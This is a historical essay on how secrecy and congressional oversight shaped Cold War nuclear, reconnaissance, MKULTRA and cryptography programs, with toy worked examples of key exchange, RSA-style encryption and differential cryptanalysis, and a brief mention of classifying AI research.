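The judge based his decision mainly on the harm a mistake could do. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning favors the government whenever officials can describe a terrible enough disaster, even if publication would make it only slightly more likely. The judge was also poorly placed to estimate that likelihood. Eminent scientists had submitted sworn statements for both sides, and he declined to appoint a panel of independent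 experts because he thought it would only add more opinions.

The injunction failed because other people could work out the secret too. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which another newspaper published. The government dropped the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

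The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret. The question may come up again with AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test, and he gave great weight to the existence of a specific law covering it. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law for AI.

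### The power of the Joint Committee

Congress had far better access to nuclear secrets than the courts did, through the Joint Committee's nine senators and nine representatives. The 1946 act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. A 1954 law extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to provide any nuclear information the committee requested. It also strengthened the AEC's duty to review Restricted Data and publish what it safely could.

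The Joint Committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee. During the war, by contrast, Harry Truman's investigators could not find out what a plutonium factory was for. Other committees still heard little. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

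The members also had time and help to learn the subject. They did not have to give up another committee seat to serve, and many stayed for years. The committee had about 20 staff when most committees could hire only ten, and it could borrow experts from the agencies.

Every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to the Joint Committee. From 1955 the committee wrote a yearly bill authorizing AEC programs, and its senators held the hearings on nominees to run the agency. From 1951 the AEC had to give the committee 30 days' notice before sharing Restricted Data with another country, so that Congress could block the deal. Congress later applied similar rules to other decisions, and the threat of a veto was often enough to make the AEC change its decision. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress could not fully re-create the committee today.

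In 1961 the legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

### Overseer or promoter?

The committee mostly used its power to expand the nuclear program. It was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a cautious AEC to do more. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. Green and Rosenthal thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission," in that its members believed in nuclear power and wanted more of it. The committee rejected budget limits that ruled out projects it liked, and sometimes started projects that the president's officials opposed.

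Some of the Joint Committee's own members were uneasy. In 1960 Representative Craig Hosmer complained that the committee and the AEC had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon, and by how much influence Rickover had over its support for nuclear ships costing billions of dollars.

The rest of Congress could do little to correct this. The Joint Committee had access to Restricted Data that other committees lacked, and from 1954 it could classify its own information. It usually presented the House and Senate with identical bills and reports, which they rarely changed. The committee and the executive therefore settled many important questions in private negotiations, without public debate.

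By the early 1970s, the safety of nuclear power plants had become a public issue. Critics objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee in August 1977. The replacement provision in the U.S. Code transferred the committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" to ordinary House and Senate committees.

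In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the Joint Committee as a possible model for overseeing intelligence. A senior Republican Senate aide disagreed, saying in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) that the old committee "wasn't really that effective". But it was very effective at getting information and winning arguments with the AEC. Its weakness was that members who wanted the program to grow had little reason to look for bad news.

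### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected 18 people with plutonium. In an April 1947 memo, the AEC told officials to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported on the memo when it came to light.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed to investigate radiation research on people from 1944 to 1974, traced how the policy worked in its 1995 *ACHRE Report*. Until at least April 1949, the AEC had its public relations and insurance staff review medical papers before it declassified them. In February 1948 the insurance branch warned that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", although it did not predict serious harm to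 the AEC. The committee concluded that officials had kept wartime experiments secret out of concern about publicity and lawsuits, even where they did not invoke national security.

Later experiments were less secret. By 1955 the AEC classified less than 5 percent of its medical program, and after about 1950 the government rarely hid the existence of radiation research on people. But in March 1955 George LeRoy, an adviser to the AEC, told a Senate subcommittee that considerable information had still not reached doctors and scientists.

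The Joint Committee had a legal right to know about the experiments and the 1947 policy, but it is unclear whether it knew. If AEC officials did not tell the committee, they broke their duty to keep it informed, and its members did not ask the questions that would have exposed this. If officials did tell the committee, its members let them use secrecy to protect the agency from lawsuits. The second possibility is worse, but in both cases the committee's exceptional legal powers did not help the people in the experiments.

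A House energy subcommittee published *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* in November 1986, nine years after the Joint Committee closed, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. President Clinton's inquiry followed a 1993 newspaper investigation of the plutonium injections. Its members concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the government's later failure to be honest about it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

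## Spy planes, satellites and the Church Committee, 1954–1978

The CIA had no overseer like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the 1950s it helped develop a spy plane and a spy satellite and experimented with mind control, and almost nobody in Congress knew. The plane and the satellite were among the great intelligence successes of the Cold War. The mind-control experiments, in which the CIA drugged people without their knowledge, produced nothing useful.

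### The U-2

By 1950 American officials could not count the Soviet Union's bombers or find its nuclear plants. Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that came near the border, and much of the interior was out of range. Lockheed offered the US Air Force a light jet, built partly like a glider, that would fly at 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet interceptors. The Air Force turned it down. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) recounts how a panel of scientists led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, then took the design to President Eisenhower. He approved it in November 1954 and gave it to the CIA, because a military aircraft over Soviet territory might start a war.

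The aircraft also needed a better camera. Standard aerial cameras could show details as small as 20 to 25 feet from a height of 33,000 feet. Analysts wanted to see details smaller than 10 feet from about twice that height, which required a camera almost four times as good. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer, used a computer to trace how light would pass through trial lenses, and ground the most difficult surfaces himself. Lockheed had the aircraft flying by August 1955 and delivered the fleet on time and under budget.

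The U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar tracked it from the start, and Moscow protested privately within days. According to CIA (1995), a collection of declassified records that includes an internal history of the satellite program, Soviet leaders did not want to admit publicly that they could not defend their airspace. The flights were therefore kept secret mostly from Americans. Airline pilots reported the high, glinting aircraft as UFOs, and Air Force investigators who matched the sightings to U-2 flight logs could not tell the pilots what they had seen.

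Land and James Killian, another of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, had suggested in 1956 that if a U-2 went down, the government should admit to the flights and say that they guarded against surprise attack, but nobody took up the idea. When Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960, American officials told a prepared story about weather research, and the Soviets then revealed that they had captured him alive. The public learned of the U-2's real work almost four years after its first flight over the Soviet Union. The CIA released a heavily cut version of Pedlow and Welzenbach's history only in 1998, and a much fuller one in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013).

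### CORONA

CORONA put cameras in orbit, where Soviet missiles could not reach them. It grew out of a large Air Force satellite program that was late and had attracted press speculation about spying from space. In February 1958 the Pentagon officially cancelled the part of that program most likely to work soon, then secretly restarted it under the CIA and the Air Force. The cancellation infuriated contractors who did not know about the plan. The government could not hide the launches, so it announced them as a scientific series called Discoverer, which would carry mice and monkeys.

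From February 1959 to June 1960, the team launched twelve rockets, eight of them with cameras, and recovered no film. The satellites did not come back, so engineers had to work out each fault from radio signals. Richard Bissell, who ran the program for the CIA, said that after a repair, "if it fails again you know you've inferred wrong". One satellite ejected its capsule near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen because of a programming error. Another crashed into the Pacific with four mice aboard. Film tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the cameras until Eastman Kodak replaced its acetate base with polyester. The small rockets that steadied the capsule during descent tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas.

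On 19 August 1960 an aircraft near Hawaii caught a capsule of film from a spy satellite as it fell by parachute. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in the pictures. Failures continued, and only 12 of the first 30 missions through 1962 were productive. The satellites kept flying until 1972, and their pictures showed every Soviet complex for launching medium-range and intercontinental missiles.

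A week before the first CORONA film came back, the New York Times described the recovery of an empty Discoverer capsule as a step toward spy satellites. The government did not acknowledge using such satellites until 1978. It declassified CORONA in February 1995, more than 34 years after the first pictures.

### How far ahead the cameras were

Ground resolution is the smallest detail an image shows. CORONA searched large areas, while GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took close-ups of chosen targets. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) web page *More Declassified History* dates GAMBIT's improved version to 1966 and its declassification to September 2011. The improved version could pick out features smaller than two feet, according to Spaceflight Now, and eventually objects as small as a baseball, according to The Space Review. The table compares these satellites with ones whose images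 anyone could buy.

| Satellite | First year | Images on sale at the time? | Ground resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA, first camera | 1960 | No | 12 meters |
| GAMBIT, first version | 1963 | No | 0.6–1.2 meters |
| GAMBIT, second version | 1966 | No | Under 0.6 meters |
| CORONA, last camera | 1967 | No | 1.5 meters |
| Landsat 1 (United States) | 1972 | Yes | 80 meters |
| SPOT 1 (France) | 1986 | Yes | 10 meters |
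| IKONOS (American company) | 1999 | Yes | 1 meter |
| WorldView-3 (American company) | 2014 | Yes | 0.3 meters |

GAMBIT was taking roughly one-meter pictures 36 years before IKONOS, the first commercial satellite to do so. This comparison understates GAMBIT's lead because film and digital resolution are measured differently. Film resolution is the width of the smallest visible line plus the gap beside it. Digital resolution is the width of one pixel, and it takes at least two pixels to show a line and a gap. The 0.6-meter film resolution of GAMBIT's second version therefore corresponds to pixels of about 0.3 meters, and no company sold images that sharp until WorldView-3, 48 years later.

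The US lead over the Soviet Union was far shorter. Soviet Zenit satellites were returning film by 1962, less than two years after CORONA's first success. The longer figures therefore measure how far the public was behind the classified programs.

Companies could have built such satellites much sooner. Kodak made GAMBIT's cameras and Lockheed built CORONA's upper stage, and the two companies later built the camera and spacecraft for IKONOS. But the early satellites dropped their film in capsules, so every batch of pictures required another rocket. Digital cameras removed that need by radioing their images to the ground. The intelligence agencies launched one in December 1976, when the sensors and the computers to handle the data were still very expensive.

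Few customers would have paid for the images anyway. A mapmaker or mining company that wanted a sharp picture of its own country could hire an airplane. Only governments badly needed pictures of places where airplanes could not go, and the American government had its own satellites.

The law was also an obstacle. Under a classified policy from the Carter years, American civilian satellites could not show details smaller than 10 meters. President Reagan dropped that limit in 1988, after French and Soviet organizations had begun selling images with a resolution of 10 meters or better. A 1984 law let companies apply for imaging licences, but the government did not license a one-meter satellite until 1994. The company behind IKONOS then took five years to get one working, and lost its first satellite at launch. American companies could not sell images of Israel sharper than two meters until 2020.

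Technology and its cost probably explain most of the delay up to about 1980 and in the five years after 1994. The law and the lack of buyers probably explain most of the other 14 or so years of the 36-year delay. This division is rough because a larger market would have made the sensors cheaper sooner.

In 2012 the NRO gave NASA two unused telescopes that a contractor had built for a spy satellite program. Their mirrors were 2.4 meters across, the same size as the Hubble Space Telescope's, which NASA had launched in 1990, but they had a much wider field of view. One became the basis of NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. The gift is better evidence of a lead in funding than in optics, because astronomers had known how to make such mirrors for decades but NASA struggled to pay for one new telescope.

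### Why a manager might choose not to look

Joseph and Poznansky built a mathematical model to explain how secrecy can get a risky idea tested. In the model, a researcher has an idea and a manager decides whether to put it into use. Before the manager decides, somebody can run a pilot study, which improves the idea and imperfectly indicates whether it will work. Both the pilot and the final product can bring blame for waste, deaths or a diplomatic crisis. Whoever authorizes a step takes the full blame for it, and the other person takes a share.

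In this made-up example, a pilot has a one in four chance of succeeding, and a successful idea is worth 100 points to both people. Full blame is 20 points for the pilot and 40 for using the product. Someone who did not authorize a step takes a quarter of the blame. Neither person would use the idea untested.

In an open agency, the researcher has to ask permission for the pilot. The manager expects to gain 15 points, a quarter of the difference between 100 and 40. That is less than the 20 points of blame, so the manager refuses.

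In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without asking. If it works, the manager will authorize the product and take most of the blame for it, leaving the researcher only 10 points of it. The researcher's expected gain is (100 − 10) / 4 = 22.5 points, which exceeds the 20 points of blame for the pilot. The researcher therefore goes ahead, even though the researcher and the manager have the same preferences.

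Now suppose the manager suspects a secret pilot and can check without losing points. A manager who checks must either approve the pilot, for an expected loss of 5 points, or stop it and get nothing. A manager who does not check expects to gain 15 points from the idea and lose only 5 to blame for the pilot, which is 10 points better than checking and stopping it.

Let *p* be the chance that the pilot succeeds, *v* the value of a successful idea, *k* the blame for the pilot, *c* the blame for using the product, and *x* the share of blame that falls on the person who did not authorize a step. The manager approves an open pilot only if *k* < *p*(*v* − *c*). The researcher will run a secret one if *k* < *p*(*v* − *xc*). Ideas between these two limits are tried only in secret. The manager prefers not to look at such a pilot if *xk* < *p*(*v* − *c*). As *x* rises toward 1, meaning that ignorance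 is no excuse, the two limits meet and secret pilots stop.

A researcher who works alone can also lie about the results. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that a manager needs an "unscrupulous patriot", someone untroubled by the pilot's ethics but anxious not to give the country a product that fails. They extend the model to Congress, which can raise *x* by passing laws that hold managers responsible for what they did not know. Congress may choose not to, because it also wants the inventions and worries that more reporting will lead to more leaks.

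The model leaves out the people researchers test an idea on, except to the extent that their suffering disturbs officials or gets them into trouble. A pilot study can therefore be worthwhile for both the researcher and the manager and still be indefensible.

### Testing the model on CORONA and MKULTRA

Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, refused to fund serious development of a satellite and barred his satellite team from building even a mockup without his approval. Congress was receiving details of the program, money was tight, and nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit. Colonel Frederic Oder, a team member, proposed announcing that the program was cancelled and moving the work to the CIA, much as later happened with CORONA.

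The second half fits CORONA badly, because Oder's team did not run a secret pilot and then use the results to win over a doubtful manager. The Soviet Union showed everyone that satellites could work when it launched Sputnik, the first one, in October 1957, and Eisenhower then approved CORONA knowingly. CORONA began after Sputnik, a period Joseph and Poznansky treat as effectively a separate case, so the Air Force might have paid for it openly by then. Secrecy hid only what the satellites were for, not the failed launches, which newspapers reported as Discoverer failures.

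In the early 1950s CIA officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control minds. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the agency's director, put a chemist named Sidney Gottlieb in charge of MKULTRA, a program to find out how to do it. Dulles set aside $300,000 free of the usual financial controls and told the bookkeepers to pay on the signatures of Gottlieb and his superior. Gottlieb's team experimented on prisoners overseas. In San Francisco it paid sex workers to bring men to a CIA apartment, where officers secretly gave them LSD and watched.

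Later in 1953 Gottlieb's team gave LSD to Frank Olson, a civilian scientist working for the Army, without telling him. Within weeks he fell to his death from a hotel window. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a letter criticizing his "poor judgment", but it was not a formal reprimand and did not affect his career. The investigators did not examine the rest of MKULTRA.

But Joseph and Poznansky also predict that managers who see the controversial details will shut down that part of the work. After Olson's death Dulles knew that Gottlieb was drugging people without their consent, though he may have avoided learning the full extent of it. He tolerated the practice, and it continued for about another decade.

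Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs' effects were too unpredictable to be useful. Joseph and Poznansky see this honesty as a sign of his patriotism. His conclusion counts equally against the secrecy, because outside scientists might have reached it years sooner if they had seen the early results.

### The 1963 inspection

The CIA had an inspector general throughout, but he worked for the director and saw only what officials showed him. The inspector general in 1957 was not told about MKULTRA, and he strongly opposed it when he learned of it later. The Senate later thought the project might have ended in 1957 if he had known.

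His successor, John Earman, inspected MKULTRA in 1963. He reported that many medical authorities considered such research unethical and that some of the activities raised legal questions, and he warned of a serious public reaction if the story came out. He recommended ending tests on unwitting people, and John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as director, suspended them. Richard Helms, the head of covert operations, argued unsuccessfully for resuming them. This episode does fit the prediction that a manager who sees the details will stop the work.

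The inspection stopped the worst practice, but nobody was held to account. The CIA kept the report internal, told the victims nothing, and continued other parts of the research under a new name. In 1973 Gottlieb destroyed the MKULTRA files on a verbal order from Helms, then the CIA's director. Joseph and Poznansky write that Gottlieb did this after Congress had asked to see the files, but Helms left the agency in February 1973, almost two years before the Senate began its investigation.

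### A few senators and a secret budget

Until the mid-1970s, small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees oversaw the CIA. They met rarely, kept few records and had almost no staff. In February 1956 CIA director Allen Dulles told two senior senators on these subcommittees, Richard Russell and Leverett Saltonstall, about the U-2 spy plane. On their advice he also told two leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, Clarence Cannon and John Taber. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, no other members of Congress officially knew about the plane until the Soviets shot one down four years later.

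Two months after his briefing, Saltonstall helped defeat a proposal by Senator Mike Mansfield for a joint committee on the CIA, modeled on the one for atomic energy. The Senate rejected it 59 to 27. Like the manager in the model, Saltonstall could easily have looked but preferred not to. He told his colleagues that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that there were subjects on which he "would rather not have" information.

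Congress had also given up its usual control over CIA spending. A 1949 law let the agency's director spend money without vouchers, the receipts auditors use to check where it went. This let the U-2 program start quickly. Bissell wrote a check and mailed it to the home of Lockheed's chief designer before there was a formal contract. Unvouchered money also paid for CORONA's cameras and Gottlieb's experiments. A former CIA historian, quoted by Joseph and Poznansky, described congressional scrutiny of the intelligence budget as somewhere between "cursory and nonexistent".

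The public knew still less. *Secrecy and the Right to Know* (Halperin and Hoffman, 1976) reported that the CIA's budget and the existence of the NRO were both secret. Halperin and Hoffman could not find out how the government had created the NRO. William Colby, a former CIA director, had conceded that publishing the agency's total budget would do no harm, but he opposed it because people would then ask for more information. Halperin and Hoffman wanted Congress to replace the president's classification rules with a law, but Congress did not pass such a law. Their proposal would have required the government to publish the existence, budgets and functions of intelligence agencies, while normally keeping codes, spies' names and the details of advanced weapons secret. For everything in between, officials would have had to weigh the risk of disclosure against the value of public debate.

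### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church of Idaho. The committee had about 150 staff and interviewed some 800 people. It obtained large numbers of secret documents, unlike Harry Truman's wartime investigators.

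In 1975 and 1976 the committee reported that:

- the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including at least eight plots against Fidel Castro, and had opened nearly a quarter of a million private letters in the United States;
- the National Security Agency had for three decades collected copies of millions of telegrams from three American telegraph companies;
- the FBI had run a campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. and to disrupt lawful political groups.

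The committee said that the MKULTRA tests showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life". Because Gottlieb's files had been destroyed, it relied heavily on the inspector general's 1963 report. The inspection had changed little for the victims at the time, but it became some of the best evidence of what had happened to them. In 1977 the CIA found thousands of pages of financial records that had escaped destruction, and the Senate held another hearing.

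The Church Committee could not establish whether any president had ordered the assassination plots. Officials had spoken in hints and euphemisms so that presidents could deny knowing about the plots. This let blame shift between the CIA and the White House, much as Joseph and Poznansky describe it shifting between a scientist and a director.

Most of these operations were not technically advanced. Opening letters and copying telegrams took little more than access and the cooperation of a few companies. The secrecy rules that kept satellites hidden from Soviet spies also kept these programs hidden from American courts and voters, and for 20 years or more no overseer outside the agencies stopped them.

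The House ran its own investigation under Representative Otis Pike, which looked more closely at what intelligence cost and how often it had failed to predict events. In January 1976 the House voted not to publish Pike's report without the president's approval, but the text leaked to a newspaper.

### The permanent committees

The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, by 72 votes to 22. The House created its own in July 1977, by a narrower margin. Both committees had their own staff and a say over intelligence budgets. The Senate committee could also propose publishing classified information, and if the president objected, the full Senate would decide.

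The Senate limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years and the House to six, apparently to avoid long-serving enthusiasts like those on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Senate also reserved some seats for members of the older committees that had handled intelligence. The term limits made it harder for the agencies to win members over, but they also forced members to leave soon after they had learned a difficult subject.

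The Senate resolution that founded the committee said agencies should keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase from the 1946 atomic energy law. This only expressed what the Senate wanted, but President Carter ordered the agencies to do it in January 1978, and Congress made it law in 1980. The new committees could now examine the NRO's budget every year, although the government did not admit that the office existed until 1992.

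## Secret and public cryptography, 1970–1990

In late 1977 the Senate's new intelligence committee began investigating whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had weakened a cipher meant for civilian use. Until then the NSA had faced almost no domestic competition in making and breaking codes. But people could develop new ideas in cryptography without large facilities, and banks and companies that used computers had their own reasons to want secure messages. University researchers had begun to publish ideas that intelligence agencies regarded as secret.

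### How to agree on a key in public

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. With the ciphers that armies used in the 1960s, the sender and the recipient needed the same key, so someone had to deliver it to both of them in advance. Public-key encryption lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

One form of it, key exchange, works even with small numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben publicly agree to use the numbers 5 and 17.

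- Ana secretly picks 3. She raises 5 to the power of 3, which gives 125, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 6.
- Ben secretly picks 7. He raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 17 and sends Ana the remainder, 10.
- Ana raises Ben's 10 to the power of 3, which gives 1,000. Dividing by 17 leaves 14.
- Ben raises Ana's 6 to the power of 7, which gives 279,936. Dividing by 17 also leaves 14.

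They can now use 14 as their key. They get the same answer because both have in effect raised 5 to the power of 21 (3 times 7). An eavesdropper knows 5, 17, 6 and 10, but needs Ana's 3 or Ben's 7 to find the key. With numbers this small, trying one power of 5 after another soon gives the answer. But the remainders jump around (5, 8, 6, 13, 14, 2, 10), and no known method lets an ordinary computer work backwards from them when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, although working forwards is still easy.

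### The discovery at GCHQ

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of encryption keys. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought secure communication obviously required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the recipient of a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows what was added and can subtract it. Ellis realized that no shared secret was needed if the recipient took part in the encryption.

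Ellis worked out in bed one night that the same thing was possible in principle with written messages. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) describes three enormous hypothetical tables that anyone could consult. The recipient looks up a random number in the first table and sends the result to the sender, who uses it to scramble the message with the second table. The recipient then unscrambles the message with the third table and the original random number. An interceptor without that number would have to search about 2<sup>100</sup> entries. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis needed a mathematical formula that behaved like them, but he could not find one.

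Clifford Cocks found a way to encrypt messages with a publicly announced number in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. A colleague described the problem to him one afternoon, and he solved it at home that evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the method. For example, a recipient might choose the primes 3 and 5 and announce their product, 15. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the power of 15, divides the result by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those two remainders is 7. Only someone who knows the primes can work out these decoding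 steps.

Two months later Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, described a third approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It resembles sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and returns the box, and the recipient removes the second lock and opens it. Williamson later simplified this into the key exchange that Ana and Ben used, which he wrote up in August 1976.

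### The open discovery

In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key encryption at a computer conference, but they did not yet have a practical method. Ellis read their paper and wrote in a classified note that July that the pair had little idea how to find one, as NSA historian Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*. Diffie and Hellman soon found the key exchange and published it in November. An NSA official who had seen their new work had already concluded in an internal memo in October that the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

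Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT circulated a method almost identical to Cocks's in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978. The method became known as RSA, after their initials. As a student in 1974, Ralph Merkle had devised a different way for strangers to agree on a key, but it did not appear in a journal until 1978. Schneier credits him alongside Diffie and Hellman in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998).

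| Idea | Secret paper | First open publication | Idea lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with two secret primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

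The last figure is probably too low, because Ellis says that Williamson had the idea long before writing it up. Counting from Williamson's paper of January 1974, which used closely related mathematics, would give a lead of nearly three years. The first figure could also be too low. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, claimed without offering evidence that his agency had thought of public-key encryption before GCHQ.

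GCHQ did not publish its papers until December 1997. By then open researchers had gone beyond them. Diffie and Hellman's November paper also introduced digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and Ellis does not claim that GCHQ had thought of those. Merkle and Hellman published another type of public-key system, which turned out to be weak. Ellis concedes that nobody in the secret world had anticipated it.

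### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ studied how to put Cocks's method into practice and decided that it would cost too much. Computers of the time were so slow that the method would have needed special hardware, and even then it would have been slow. The expense defeated Ellis's aim of saving money on delivering keys. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on a 1,600-bit key.

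He also could not prove that the method was secure, and wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He knew that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either, but it still worried him. Open journals were publishing relevant research on the difficulty of computations, and he regretted that he lacked the background to understand it.

The MIT researchers had no proof either, but they could invite anyone to look for flaws. After *Scientific American* described their method in August 1977, 7,000 people asked for the full report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Cocks learned of the MIT work when he happened to read the magazine over lunch.

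GCHQ had told its allies about public-key encryption, but they were slow to use it too. The American armed forces' first public-key device, a secure telephone called the STU-III, dates from the 1980s, according to Schneier. GCHQ therefore had the idea up to six years before open researchers did, but had no lead in fielding it. Its government users already had a way to deliver keys, even if it was costly. Public-key encryption was far more useful to people who had never met, such as a shop and its customers on a computer network. Cocks says he did not foresee that market.

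### Differential cryptanalysis

The agencies kept a method of breaking ciphers secret for much longer. Open researchers found it while studying the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher at the center of the Senate's inquiry. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for proposals for a standard cipher in 1973 and 1974, chose one from IBM, and adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a 56-bit key and repeating the same operation for 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four.

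The bureau published the whole cipher, including the tables, but IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such tables. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the results differ. The invented table below replaces three bits with two. The two inputs in each row differ only in their first two bits, so their difference is written 110, with a 1 for each bit that differs.

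| Two inputs | Their outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 110 | 01 and 10 | 11 |
| 001 and 111 | 11 and 00 | 11 |
| 010 and 100 | 00 and 11 | 11 |
| 011 and 101 | 10 and 00 | 10 |

Of the four possible output differences, 11 occurs three times out of four, while 00 and 01 never occur. The attacker can use this without knowing the key, because the key doesn't change the difference between the two inputs. Before each lookup, the cipher flips each input bit whose corresponding key bit is 1, and it flips the same bits in both messages.

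The output difference then reveals part of the key. If the attacker encrypts 000 and 110 and the outputs differ by 10, the numbers that reached the table must have been 011 and 101. The key must therefore be 011 or 101, two of the eight possibilities. Further pairs can narrow the choice.

In a full cipher, the attacker sees only the result of the last round and has to guess how the difference changed in each round before it. The chance of guessing right shrinks with every round. If each round had a three in four chance of producing the expected difference, the attacker's guess would hold through all 16 rounds for about 1 pair in 100. At one in four, it would hold for about 1 pair in 4 billion.

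Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's DES designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they had chosen the cipher's tables to resist differential cryptanalysis. For each table, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference, and one rule allowed no more than 8 of those pairs to produce the same output difference. Other rules forced the differences to spread, so that an attacker had to predict the behavior of at least 1.6 tables per round on average.

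Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented the attack at a conference in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991), they broke an eight-round version of DES in less than two minutes on a personal computer. Against the full 16 rounds, their method was slower than trying every key. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) describes an improved attack on full DES that needs 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. At eight bytes each, that is more than a million gigabytes. The attacker would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt all of it, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

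### Who was ahead of whom

Coppersmith disclosed that IBM's team had known the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussing its design rules with the NSA, the team decided that publishing them would reveal the method. Because the method worked against many ciphers, the team believed the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries. The lead in ideas was therefore 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. Biham and Shamir put the period of secrecy at 18 years because the IBM team said nothing publicly until after the two had published.

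IBM discovered the method independently, but the NSA already knew it. Nobody outside the agency knows for how long, so the NSA's lead over open research may have been longer than 16 years, while its lead over IBM could have been much shorter. A small company team working on a product for bank cash machines had caught up with the NSA on one of its most valuable techniques. Open researchers took so long partly because the IBM team kept the method secret, but also because it was hard to find. Cryptographers outside the agencies had been studying DES since the mid-1970s, and the first published work to contain some of the ideas, by Bert den Boer, appeared in 1988.

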